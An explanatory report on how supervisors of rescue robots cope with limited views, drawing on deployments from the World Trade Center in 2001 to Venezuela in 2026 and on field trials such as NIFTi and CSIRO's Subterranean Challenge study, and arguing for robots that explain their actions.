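# Human oversight of semi-autonomous rescue robots: the supervisor's restricted view and the need for explanations

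## What the supervisor of a rescue robot can and cannot see

Urban search and rescue (USAR) means finding and freeing people trapped in damaged buildings and other man-made structures. Since the collapse of the World Trade Center in 2001, rescue teams have sent robots into places too dangerous or too tight for people, while a supervisor outside assigns the robot's tasks and is responsible for the result. Suppose a robot has been told to reach a room at the far end of a burnt building. The supervisor's map shows the shortest route as a corridor straight ahead, but the robot reaches the corridor's entrance, turns away and heads in another direction. The supervisor, watching a dim video feed, has a few seconds to decide whether to stop it.

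*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on machines that plan alongside people, describes a scenario in which a robot and its supervisor start with the same map, drawn before a disaster. Only the robot then sees what has changed inside, so the supervisor may judge a valid plan to be wasteful or even unsafe. Stopping the robot in that case delays the search, and the longer a search lasts, the lower the trapped victims' chance of survival (*Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control*, 2025). But a robot with a faulty sensor can also turn away from an open corridor, and on the supervisor's screen this mistake can look exactly like a justified detour.

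### Who does what

The operator steers the robot or handles its controls directly. The supervisor gives the robot its tasks, watches its progress and can intervene, but does not steer all the time. The incident commander runs the whole response, of which the robot is a small part. In LAFD's account of a 2020 fire in downtown Los Angeles, where the city's fire department first used a robotic firefighting vehicle, the incident commander was an assistant chief, who declared the fire knocked down after three and a half hours of work across three buildings. (Papers on robot planning often call the supervisor a "commander". They mean the person directing the robot, not the person directing the incident.)

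In real missions, several organisations share these jobs. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024. Two weeks after the fire, a damaged reactor contained an explosive, shock-sensitive gas, and somebody had to open a valve beside it to let in an inert gas. The Technical University of Darmstadt operated the ground robot. The regional emergency services led the task force and flew the drones, the German Rescue Robotics Center advised and coordinated, and two fire brigades handled logistics and safety. Throughout, the robot's operators relied on a member of the plant's crisis team to identify the damaged reactor in the camera images and help them decide which valve to turn.

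### From remote control to autonomy

The more choices a robot makes, the more its supervisor has to understand about them. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2016) describes a range from teleoperation, in which a person controls every function over a continuous data link, to full autonomy, in which the robot completes its mission without human intervention. Between these, a semi-autonomous robot leaves the high-level decisions to the person and handles some of the rest, such as finding its own way to a point the person has marked. The paper also describes robots that search a bounded area alone and stop to alert someone when they find a survivor, though in 2016 these existed only as experimental systems.

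The line between semi-autonomous operation and teleoperation is blurry. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-robot contest run by the US defence research agency, operators studied camera and laser images and told their robots exactly where to place each foot. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that some people would call this semi-autonomous operation and others pure teleoperation.

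Reports from 2025 and 2026 place most robots in service near the teleoperated end. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) describes machines such as Colossus, the firefighting robot used at the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, as tools controlled by trained personnel. The robot at the German plant had no autonomy during its mission. Researchers took snake robots to Venezuela after the earthquakes of June 2026. Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (2026) calls them research prototypes. They needed a person to operate them with a game controller, while software coordinated the segments of the body. The vehicle that Hyundai developed with South Korea's National Fire Agency is slightly more autonomous. According to Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first*, its driving system scans the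 terrain and helps guide it around hazards while crews outside watch live video.

None of these accounts includes a count of the world's rescue robots, so "most" is a judgement from scattered cases, though the cases agree. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) adds that many deployed robots that act by themselves still follow fixed rules and hand-tuned shortcuts, which adapt poorly to shifting rubble and blocked passages.

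Competition robots can do more than this, but their teams still often take the controls. In November 2026 the University of Maryland's team RoboScout won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots help medics to find and assess casualties. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* (2026), relaying a report by Ars Technica, states that the team controlled its systems manually for almost 40% of the time in each run, although they can act autonomously. *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control* describes full autonomy in high-risk missions as the field's long-term objective.

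### Four causes of the restricted view

The supervisor's poor view has at least four causes that call for different remedies, so a better camera alone would not fix it.

A robot's sensors may have a narrow field of view, or conditions may degrade them. The operators at the German plant had three cameras, at the front, at the rear and on the gripper, plus a drawing of the robot's current joint positions. The building was dark in late autumn, with debris on the floor and metal hanging from the ceiling. Before the mission, the team had put yellow tape on the tip of the tool so that the operators could find it in the picture. The operators took about ten minutes to cover what Lichtenfeld and colleagues describe as a short distance to the valve.

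Communication can fail even when the sensors are good. The Darmstadt group had a module with depth cameras, a laser scanner and thermal cameras, but it needed Wi-Fi. The team could not set up a Wi-Fi link across the safety distance of some 200 metres in the time available, and brick walls reinforced with steel weakened the signal badly. The robot's own low-bandwidth radio carried little more than basic video and control commands, so the team left the module behind, also because it was not sealed against the corrosive air. A drone flight meant to give the operators a second viewing angle indoors was abandoned for lack of signal. The problem also occurs elsewhere. The US Department of Homeland Security tested a robot dog and portable radio networks with first responders in 2026, partly because tactical teams may work deep inside buildings where radio coverage is unreliable, according to its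 programme manager (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026).

A disaster can make the supervisor's map out of date. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) describes a typical arrangement, in which a person outside directs the robot using a map of the building that may no longer be accurate. A corridor on the map may now be full of rubble. This is worse than darkness or a dropped signal, which the supervisor would notice, because an old map looks as complete as a current one. Teams still need old information, though. At the German plant, the operators used the valve's expected height of 1.5 metres to rehearse on a similar valve in another building and have a longer tool made.

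Finally, a supervisor's attention is limited. In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco recorded eight people with search-and-rescue experience thinking aloud as they drove robots through a test arena to look for victims. One said, "I've sort of lost focus on what I'm supposed to be doing", because navigation had drawn attention away from the search. Earlier work by Yanco and Drury found that even in a timed search, operators spend an average of 30% of their time solely on working out, or working out again, where the robot is and what is happening around it. More robots make this harder. *ASAP-MO* (2025), a field report on several robots working together, cites DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground competition, as a demonstration of how hard it can be to oversee a fleet.

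### Situation awareness

All four causes damage situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, the most widely accepted, has three levels: perceiving the things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. For an operator at the German plant, seeing a large vessel on the screen is perception, knowing that it is the damaged reactor is comprehension, and foreseeing that a dropped tool might set off the gas inside it is projection. The team fastened the tool firmly to the gripper because of that risk.

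Drury and colleagues found this definition too general for analysing how people work with robots, so they used a more detailed one that Drury, Scholtz and Yanco had made in 2003. It treats people and robots separately because their needs differ. Three of its parts apply to one person working with one robot. The person must understand the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, and know how certain that understanding is. The robot must have the person's commands and any limits that might require it to change course or refuse an order. The person must also stay aware of the overall mission and the progress towards it.

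Drury and colleagues derived five categories from the parts that concern the person and sorted their eight participants' remarks into them. Each participant used two interfaces, one built around a three-dimensional map and one built around video. The table gives the combined number of remarks for both interfaces, calculated from the published percentages. There were 192 remarks in all, many of which fitted no category clearly or fitted more than one.

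| Category | What the operator has to know | Remarks showing awareness | Remarks showing its lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the robot is in relation to landmarks | 28 | 31 |
| Activities | What the robot is doing, and how it is moving | 20 | 4 |
| Surroundings | Which obstacles are close to it | 39 | 43 |
| Status | Its health, its mode and what that mode allows | 3 | 15 |
| Overall mission | How far the task has progressed | 0 | 6 |

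The map interface did better for location and status, and the video interface for surroundings and activities. The status row is the most relevant to explanations. Both robots had a "safe" mode that slowed and stopped them before they hit anything, and operators kept forgetting about it. One operator, unaware that the mode was holding the robot back, said, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole." The counts are small, and people probably comment on a robot's mode mainly when it gets in their way, which would exaggerate the imbalance. Still, a single automatic function left experienced rescuers wondering why the robot would not move.

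### Mental models and contrastive explanations

That operator may well have judged the hole correctly but been wrong about the robot. A mental model is what a person believes about the scene and about the robot's abilities, goals and likely actions. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a paper on assistive rather than rescue robots, uses a similar but narrower notion that covers the person's model of the world and of what the robot can do. Situation awareness concerns the present moment, whereas a person uses a mental model to work out what the robot ought to do next, and is therefore surprised when it does something else.

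In the formal account given in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), the robot plans using its own model, and the person predicts its behaviour using their model of the robot. If the models differ, the robot's plan can differ from the one the person expects, even though neither has reasoned badly.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", where "that" is what the person expected. The right answer therefore depends on the expectation. A supervisor who expected the robot to take the corridor wants to know what is wrong with the corridor. Telling them about rubble there would not help if they had expected the robot to wait at the entrance for instructions, because they would want to know why it moved at all. People seldom say what they expected, so the robot or its designer has to infer it from what they probably believe. Model reconciliation,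 which explains a plan by correcting the beliefs that make it look wrong, depends on this inference.

### Status reports and explanations

Rescue robots mostly send back status reports, which describe a state of the world or of the robot, such as "Room 207 is clear." An explanation gives a reason for something the robot did, as in "I skipped 203 because it is blocked." RoboScout's system at the Triage Challenge produced status reports in the form of colour-coded pins on the medics' tablets, which marked who needed help most urgently (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*).

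A good status report is sometimes all a supervisor needs, but the supervisor still has to work out how the reported facts explain the robot's actions. The experiment by Drury and colleagues shows how this goes wrong. The video interface had a panel that turned yellow when an obstacle was about a foot away and red when it was less than half a foot away. To understand from a red panel why the robot wasn't moving, an operator had to remember that safe mode was on and what it did. The message "I have stopped because safe mode keeps me from going closer to the wall on the right" would have explained this directly.

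An explanation could help a supervisor oversee the robot in three ways. It could provide information: learning that 203 is blocked corrects the supervisor's map, whatever they think of the robot's decision. It could justify the plan by giving the supervisor a reason to let it go ahead. It could also expose an error. If a robot reports turning away "because the corridor is blocked", somebody can check that claim, perhaps with a second camera or by asking a firefighter who came out that way five minutes ago. If the corridor is open, the supervisor has grounds to stop the robot and some idea of what has gone wrong with it. The team at the German plant checked its own success in a similar way. After the operators had turned the valve, a drone outside the building filmed a flowmeter to confirm that the gas was moving. An explanation such as "This is the best available route" gives the supervisor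 nothing to test, and it would sound just as reassuring if the robot had mistaken smoke for a wall.

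## Operators at the World Trade Center, in a Miami drill and in Venezuela

People teleoperated every robot that rescue teams sent into the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, so there were no robot decisions to explain. The operators' difficulties show how easily someone can misread a scene through a robot's camera, even when the robot only follows commands.

### World Trade Center, 2001

Robin Murphy led one of the four groups of scientists who took robots to the World Trade Center site between 11 and 21 September 2001, in the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue (USAR). *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the robot they used most, a tracked vehicle the size of a shoebox, built to inspect pipes and air ducts. It weighed 4.5 kilograms and moved at less than 8 centimetres a second. A cable connected it to a control unit slightly larger than a laptop and carried power,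 commands and colour video.

Rescuers used robots at the World Trade Center because little else could search the gaps in the rubble, called voids. Most voids were less than a metre wide, and the fire below still heated them. Smoke and fire interfered with the scent that search dogs follow. Cameras on poles could see only about 2 metres in, and many melted in the first hours. The robots routinely went in 5 to 20 metres. Rescuers expected any survivors to be in the basement, so the operators often looked for a way down, or for looser rubble that cranes could clear quickly, as much as for people.

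The operators' searches were short. Rescue teams called the robots out eight times, used them four times and searched eight voids. The average run lasted 6 minutes and 44 seconds, and the longest 24 minutes and 40 seconds. During one twelve-hour night shift, the team searched for a total of 13 minutes, in two attempts that each ended when a robot broke down, and spent most of the remaining time waiting. Several times, rescuers walked away rather than wait for a robot to start, so the operators learned to keep the robots switched on and to deliver a picture within two minutes of a request. Any explanation from a robot would have had to fit into the same few minutes.

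No one found a survivor with a robot, though the operators did find several sets of human remains.

### What the operators missed

In *Human-Robot Interactions During the Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue Response* (2003), Jennifer Casper and Robin Murphy reviewed the data from the World Trade Center and reported 17 findings. Only some concern operators who failed to see or understand something. Others cover the effect of the environment, the skills that people and robots needed, the social organisation of the rescue and the timing of communication. But the operators' difficulties feature prominently in the paper's eleven recommendations, which call for research into interfaces that support perception, and for formal models of the robot's state, the state of the world and what the searchers have already observed.

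Murphy's article reports that many voids were full of office paper, into which the robots sank, and that something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of a run. Even a clear picture gave no sense of depth. One larger robot, the Solem, could project a grid of laser light onto the scene to help its operator judge distances, but people found the grid hard to interpret. Operators also could not see to the side, so robots often drove over something, or got stuck against an obstacle, that lay just outside the picture. Headroom was a serious problem too, since the spaces were tight in every direction.

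The team could only roughly estimate a robot's position. The small robots had no instrument for measuring distance travelled, so the team judged it by the length of cable that had gone into the hole. The Solem had such an instrument, but the rough ground soon made its readings useless.

Experienced operators spent about 10% of the small robots' running time adjusting the headlights. This had almost no effect, because the camera automatically compensated for the change in brightness. The operators knew this, but said afterwards that they had been trying anything to get a better view of a place where they recognised nothing. Their case suggests that explanations can't always make up for a bad view. They already understood how the robot worked, so a message about the camera's automatic compensation would not have given them the usable picture they lacked.

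Better information might have done more to prevent other errors. In an average run, the robot spent 8.9% of the time either stranded with its belly on rubble or, if it was the model that could change shape, in the wrong shape for the ground. Murphy attributes these errors to missing sensors and poor interfaces. Sensors for the robot's tilt and the load on its tracks might at least have shown the operator that it was stranded.

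The worst failure was in interpreting the video, not in handling the robot. In a hollow steel beam in the wreckage of Tower 2, the robot's camera passed a torso, a head and a hand. Many members of the rescue task force watched the video repeatedly but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Tampa noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tapes later. Nobody knows what the other voids on the site held, so the number of similar misses is unknown.

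The people at the site were exhausted and short of time, while the reviewers in Tampa were rested and could stop the tape. The remains were badly burned and covered in the same grey dust as everything else. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be enough for search and rescue, particularly when people are tired, and recommends that control units record video and play it back. Contrastive explanation offers little help in a case like this, because it starts when something surprises a person. The watchers saw a beam with one body in it and had no reason to ask anything.

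### Why the robots had so little software

A year before the attack, researchers had demonstrated a program that might have helped. It ran on a robot called Urban and drew the operator's attention to skin colour, heat, changes in colour and movement. It did not run on Urban's successor, the Packbot, which rescue teams rejected for the rubble pile anyway because it was visibly an early prototype. The small robots that did go in had no interface that let a computer control them.

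The program probably would not have found the head and the hand. Heat was useless as a cue inside the pile because the surroundings were too hot for thermal cameras to pick out a survivor, and burnt remains under dust show little skin colour. Murphy still thought such cueing was more promising than autonomy. She considered autonomous control unrealistic in rubble at that time, and undesirable in the near term because rescue workers did not trust it. In her view, robots would be used much like search dogs. A handler would carry one to a promising spot, send it in, work out with other rescuers what it had found, and move on.

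### The second person

Each robot on the pile needed two people, at first because one had to handle the cable or safety rope while the other drove. Murphy cites an analysis of the videotapes that found the handler pulled the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. Together, that is more than two pulls a minute.

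The Solem was the only wireless robot the teams used on the pile, and they tied a rope to it as well. It had 1 minute and 40 seconds of intermittent signal loss and then, seven minutes into its run, lost its connection completely on the way back to the entrance. The team estimated it was 9 to 12 metres away. The rope broke when they pulled on it, and they never recovered the robot.

Members of the task force stood around the two handlers and helped them interpret the picture. The tapes show the view from the robots' cameras, but the New York police did not permit filming of the surroundings, so there is little record of how the handlers and their helpers worked. A training exercise two months later gave researchers the chance to study people at work with the robots.

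### Miami, November 2001

In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) followed five operators through a 16-hour disaster drill with teleoperated robots. They coded what the team said during the work, rather than asking people afterwards how well they had understood the scene. For each remark, they recorded who spoke to whom, its form, its topic and its purpose. To give two invented examples, "Is that the wall we came in by?" would be a question about the robot's position, asked to obtain information, and "Go left around the pipe" would be an instruction about navigation. These labels let researchers count how much of the talk served to understand the scene and how much served to move the robot.

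With this method, nobody has to interrupt the search to ask questions, and the talk is part of the job. Its weakness is that an operator who says nothing may understand everything or be completely lost.

The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the state of the robot and its surroundings than navigating. They had particular difficulty fitting the robot's view into what they knew of the site as a whole. An operator might see a pipe clearly on the screen, for example, and still not know which side of the building it was on.

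Operators dealt with this by asking teammates at the site for the information they needed to complete their mental model, and the team worked out search strategies together. A teammate whose hands are free can study the picture while the operator drives, and one who has walked around the outside of the building knows where the hole lies in relation to the street. A teammate can also notice that the operator is confused and speak up before being asked, which no interface of the time could do.

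In *Up from the Rubble* (2005), which draws on three disaster responses and nine field exercises, Murphy and Burke report that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one working alone. They link this to the operators' shared view, which lets them build a common understanding of the scene. The ratio deserves some caution, because if lone operators seldom found anyone, a handful of extra finds by pairs could make it very large. It is also hard to separate the benefit of discussing the scene from the benefit of having a second person look at it. Extra viewers are not sufficient by themselves, since a whole task force at the World Trade Center watched the same video and missed two sets of remains.

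Five operators in one drill are enough to show that the difficulty is real, since they were doing something close to the actual job, at length and under realistic conditions. They are also enough to suggest what designers should look at, but not to establish what proportion of the average rescue operator's time goes to understanding the scene. Remarks by the same person are not independent, so a large number of remarks does not make up for a small number of speakers, and one talkative or badly confused operator could shift the result considerably. The Miami finding is more convincing because Yanco and Drury's operators, in a different setting and with different robots, also spent much of their time re-establishing where they were.

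### Mexico City and Venezuela

The snake robots that Carnegie Mellon University took to Venezuela in 2026 had been to one earthquake before. *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team got a camera view of two voids that ordinary search cameras could not reach, and confirmed that an open area in the building was empty. In IEEE Spectrum's *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*, Matt Travers, one of the operators, recalls that the team spent three days with the same Red Cross crew and used the robot once. The crew relied mainly on dogs and microphones, because smell and sound travel through concrete much better than light does.

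Travers also noticed that after watching the robot move for only a couple of minutes, the rescuers could point out where they wanted it. They had evidently gained a workable idea of what it could do without any explanation from the robot. A manually controlled snake robot is well suited to learning by watching, since everything it can do is visible. Watching a robot move would reveal much less about how it chooses a route.

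Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*, its team worked from 30 June to 3 July in La Guaira, one of the cities hit hardest, alongside the Venezuelan and Colombian Red Cross and rescue teams from several other countries. They searched several sites and found no survivors.

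Clubic reports that each robot was about 1.2 metres long, with a camera in its head and a cable to a control box that held the battery. The operator uses a game controller to indicate where the robot should go, and the software works out what each joint has to do. A person could drive the two tracks of a 2001 robot directly, but a snake has a long row of joints, which must all bend in the right order and by the right amount to carry the body round a corner or over a slab. No one could manage that by hand while also searching for a victim.

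This automation took over a motor skill but left the judgement to the operator, who chose which opening to enter and decided when a void was empty. If the robot stopped making progress, the operator might well have wondered whether the cause was the rubble, the cable or the software, much as the operators in the experiment by Drury and colleagues puzzled over a safe mode they had forgotten. But the software made no route decisions for anyone to question.

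Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026) describes the best-documented search. A team with dogs had detected no survivors in a building, but infrared cameras had indicated that someone might be there. The robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening, and the searchers concluded that nobody, alive or dead, was inside. Clubic gives a depth of 4 to 6 metres for what may be the same search, and reports that a father was hoping his child was still alive.

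Finding no one in a void lets rescuers move on to another spot and gives families some information. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) quotes Beatriz Gonzalez, the Venezuelan living in Atlanta who had contacted the university, as saying that "even validating no one is there, is a huge value". But the World Trade Center tapes are a reason to be careful with such a finding, because trained rescuers looked at a picture containing three sets of remains and saw only one. The risk in La Guaira may have been smaller, since a living person who moves or calls out is much easier to notice. Some risk remained because, as in 2001, people had to interpret a video image. The camera also shows only the opening it entered, and a few metres of one void are a small part of a collapsed building.

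While Darwin Mick drove the robot, rescue workers and civilians looked at the images as they came back. Carnegie Mellon University does not describe what the onlookers contributed, but the same arrangement had helped in Miami. The team also faced a language barrier, which matters when an operator depends on other people to understand the site. Nico Zevallos-Roberts, who speaks fluent Spanish, helped the team communicate with responders and local families while Mick operated and repaired the robot.

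### What changed between 2001 and 2026

The clearest progress is in the robot's body. A jointed robot can follow bends and climb over steps inside a collapse where a pole camera cannot go, and software now handles movements that no operator could coordinate. The entry depth of 4 to 6 metres in La Guaira is at or below the bottom of the range at the World Trade Center, but depth is a poor measure of the robots because the sites were so different. Many of the voids in New York were the insides of hollow steel beams more than 10 metres long, which gave the small robots an unusually clear path that they would not have in a damaged concrete building.

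The supply of rescue robots has changed less than one might expect. In 2004, no American federal rescue team owned one. In 2026, prototypes reached La Guaira because Gonzalez asked an AI chatbot who could help and found an article about the Mexico City deployment. They arrived six days after the earthquakes. In New York, where the journey was shorter, the first response took less than six hours.

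The operator's view has also changed little. After returning from Venezuela, the team considered adding lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to build three-dimensional maps while the robot explores. According to Clubic, such maps would make it easier to guide both the operators and the rescuers. In 2001, mapping software already existed for the Urban robot, but it needed accurate distance measurements and a laser scanner too large for the shoebox-sized machines. Murphy also doubted that a scanner that measured only a flat slice would help much in a space that was tight above and below. A small sensor that maps in three dimensions would address both the size problem and Murphy's doubt, if it can survive dust and knocks.

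A live map would give operators much of the information they lacked in New York and Miami, such as the robot's position, the headroom and the obstacle just outside the camera's view. It would not have identified the hand in the steel beam. It also would not fully replace the second person, who was useful in good part because they knew what the operator had misunderstood.

None of the robots in these deployments gave explanations. When an operator didn't fully understand the situation, another person helped, using what they could see, remember or find out at the site. That works as long as people make all the decisions. If a robot picks its own route, a colleague at the entrance can still tell the operator where a wall is, but can only guess why the robot turned away from it.

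## Field tests of semi-autonomous robot teams

In December 2011, seven Italian firefighters each explored a smoke-filled tunnel with a robot that could navigate on its own. All seven began by giving the robot destinations and letting it drive, but took back control about 5 metres in, where the wreckage became thicker. About ten years later, two Australian operators watched a team of robots search a test site without guidance, and afterwards thought that the robots might hardly need them. Both groups had trouble working out what the robots were doing.

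### The tunnel accident

The firefighters were taking part in NIFTi, an EU-funded research project. In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe three trials that the project held in 2011 with the Vigili del Fuoco (Italy's national fire service) and the fire department of Dortmund, Germany. The first and last trials used the same scenario, in which a lorry has lost its load in a road tunnel and several cars have crashed. Barrels that may contain hazardous material lie among the debris, and rescuers cannot go in until someone finds the source of the smoke.

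In *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues describe the control screen, which ran on a rugged laptop. It had three main parts. The first showed video of the robot's surroundings from two cameras, one with an all-round view and one that could turn and tilt. The second was a map built from laser measurements, which recorded the layout so the operator had less to remember. The third showed the tasks and goals in the robot's plan.

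The operator could press direction controls, say "Move forward", or touch a destination on the map or the video. The kind of command determined the level of autonomy, so the screen had no switch between manual and autonomous driving. This saved the operator a step and also made it very easy to abandon autonomy.

Larochelle and colleagues included the plan so that operators would not have to wonder why the robot was doing something. They warned that the plan had to be always available, easy to understand, synchronized with the robot's actions and editable by the operator. But a list of tasks and goals shows only what the robot is due to do, so it does not explain why the robot has stopped.

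### Two trials with people at the controls

In January 2011, three professional first responders in Dortmund each had up to 15 minutes to find 15 things in a large garage using a robot. The things included crashed cars, danger signs and five dummies. Technical faults cut two of the runs short, to 10 and 13 minutes. The robot's path planner worked poorly in the clutter, so the operators steered by hand. They found 5, 8 and 11 things. All three found every car, but nobody found more than two of the dummies. Driving and looking for a way through took 8 to 10 minutes of each run, which left 2 to 5 minutes for examining the scene.

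The operators nevertheless knew the layout well. When they sketched the scene on a whiteboard, they put most objects within a metre of their true positions. They missed the dummies at least partly because the cameras sat only 50 centimetres above the floor, a poor height for looking into cars. The researchers concluded that a robot able to drive itself would give the operator more time to look around.

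In July, mixed teams of first responders and scientists explored several sites in Dortmund, including a multi-storey house that was supposedly on fire. Each team had a mission commander, an operator for the ground robot and a specialist at a remote control post. A drone pilot and two safety directors, one for each robot, worked at the scene. People still teleoperated both robots, and the researchers recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic. Most messages concerned where something was or where a robot would go next, such as "we are going to look under the staircase". The ground robot's operator usually made these announcements, so the rest of the team learned the robot's next move from the person who had decided it. If a robot chose its own moves, the team would lose this information unless the robot provided it.

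In the July exercise, the safety directors stood near the robots and had the best view of the surroundings, but the rules barred them from describing it. People at the control post often had to rely on their own reading of the screens.

### Taking back control

By December, the project had a sturdier robot with better maps, a path planner and several levels of autonomy. Each firefighter had 45 minutes of training and then about 40 minutes to assess a 25-metre stretch of real tunnel at a training ground in Montelibretti. The mission commander sat beside the firefighter at the command post, and a drone pilot worked at the scene. The robot reported aloud what it saw, whether it could carry out a command and when it was starting one. A person stood in for the speech recogniser, which removed one likely source of problems from the experiment.

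The firefighters used the robot's autonomy much less than planned. The researchers had expected them to steer only where autonomous navigation worked badly. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, reports that when something became unclear, an operator would stop setting destinations and give small movement commands, or go back to steering by hand.

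A second version of the field report by Kruijff and colleagues describes the incidents behind this retreat. Too often, the robot gave inadequate feedback when it failed at an action or stopped because it could not complete it. The firefighters often could not tell whether it had reached its goal or why it was failing to. Its spoken feedback covered whether an action was possible and when it began, but not the outcome, which the firefighters most needed to hear about. They rated their workload as average, but other measurements indicated frustration and stress. Kruijff attributes some of this to technical failures and a significant part to things being unclear.

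The project concluded that people accept a robot's autonomy less when they cannot see what it is doing and why. That is plausible, but the trial cannot establish it. Around the 5-metre mark, the path became harder just as many more objects came into view. A firefighter who understood the robot perfectly might still have taken over because it was slow, or to get a better look at a car. Kruijff and colleagues mention low speed and navigation failures as possible reasons. No firefighter used a version of the robot that explained its failures, so nobody knows how much longer such a robot would have kept their confidence.

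Bad navigation and bad communication also make each other worse. If the robot stops and reports that a pallet is too high for its tracks, the operator can steer around the pallet and then let the robot drive again. If it stops without giving a reason, the operator cannot tell when it would be safe to hand control back.

### Robin Murphy's Law

Kruijff and colleagues connect their experience with a principle formulated in 2004 by David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, and his colleagues. Woods's group called it "(Robin) Murphy's Law", after the roboticist who took robots to the World Trade Center and documented how robots failed in the field. The law says that any deployed robot will "fall short of the target level of autonomy", and that this will create or worsen a lack of ways for the robot to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem.

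The second half of the law is more interesting. A team that expects its robot to navigate by itself will build a good interface for choosing destinations. When navigation fails, the operator needs other things, such as the reason for the failure, a view good enough for steering and some sign that the robot can navigate by itself again. Designers can easily neglect these because they expect the operator to seldom need them. NIFTi fits this pattern quite well, even though its designers considered transparency from the start.

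The law is hard to refute because "target" can mean whatever the designers hoped for. It works better as advice to design the interface for the autonomy the robot will have when conditions are bad. Kruijff also reports similar experience with robots at the Fukushima nuclear plant, citing only a personal communication from the rescue roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro.

### Sixteen search missions in Australia

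In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied the system that a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Robots in the challenge searched unknown tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills, and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point when it identified an object correctly and reported its location to within 5 metres. CSIRO's team tied for the highest score at the 2021 final and came second on the tie-breaker.

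Twelve of the study's 16 missions compared robots with and without an operator's guidance. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the researchers analysed afterwards to see how often the operator had stepped in. He had teleoperated robots for less than 9 minutes of the four hours. The robots scored 4 points in each run, and two of the finds came from places where the operator had redirected a robot. Because he had done so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage without him.

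The test ran for three days at an outdoor site in Brisbane with ramps, stairs, loose ground, a tunnel and narrow gaps. The robots were tracked all-terrain vehicles and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spots. Most missions used three robots, and two used four. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 objects to find. The two operators each had about 100 hours of experience. On each of three courses, each operator first ran a mission with full powers, then watched the robots search the same course on their own.

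In the first kind of mission, the operator could steer a robot, give it a waypoint to drive to, assign it a task or mark an area as a priority. The robots then divided the work by bidding for tasks, so that the best-placed and best-equipped robot took each one. They spent 70% of mission time in this directed form of autonomy and 12% without any direction. The operators steered for only about two minutes per mission. (The study calls them operators throughout, although for most of the time they were supervising.)

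In the second kind, "full autonomy" meant that the robots chose where to go. The operator started them and could not guide them afterwards, even if one was stuck. But the operator still checked every object that the robots reported, because their detectors raised many false alarms, and a safety observer walked behind each robot with an emergency stop. The team had also placed radio relays around the course in advance, since the robots could not decide where to drop them.

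### Where the operator made a difference

Teams guided by an operator found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the robots alone, but the lists for the individual missions add up to 79. The higher figure seems to include two objects that the operator reviewed after time had run out. The table shows the counts from the mission lists.

| Course and operator | Robots | Found with guidance | Found without guidance |
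|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 3 | 16 | 16 |

Scores were equal in three of the six pairs of missions, and one bad run accounts for 7 of the 11 objects by which the totals differ. In that run, the robots found six objects in the first 12.5 minutes and then only one more, at 25 minutes. An added obstacle had created a narrow gap. One robot got past it, but the software generated no task on the far side, so the robot did not continue. The operator thought steering it past a chair and a little further, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. The failure was not inevitable, since the unguided robots found 14 objects on the same course with the other operator watching.

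Guided teams did better on other measures too. They found their first object after an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds. They covered about 17,700 square metres in total, compared with 15,900. They also needed two emergency stops rather than three, but these counts are too small to be useful evidence about safety.

When operators guided the robots, they reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and effort, and they were slower to look at what the robots had found. On average, they looked at a detection after 1 minute and 43 seconds in the guided missions and after 1 minute and 8 seconds in the others. In the guided mission of the first pair, a robot detected the mannequin representing a survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the detection until almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported it only at 13 minutes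 and 50 seconds. In the unguided mission, a robot detected the mannequin more than three minutes later, but the operator reported it six minutes earlier.

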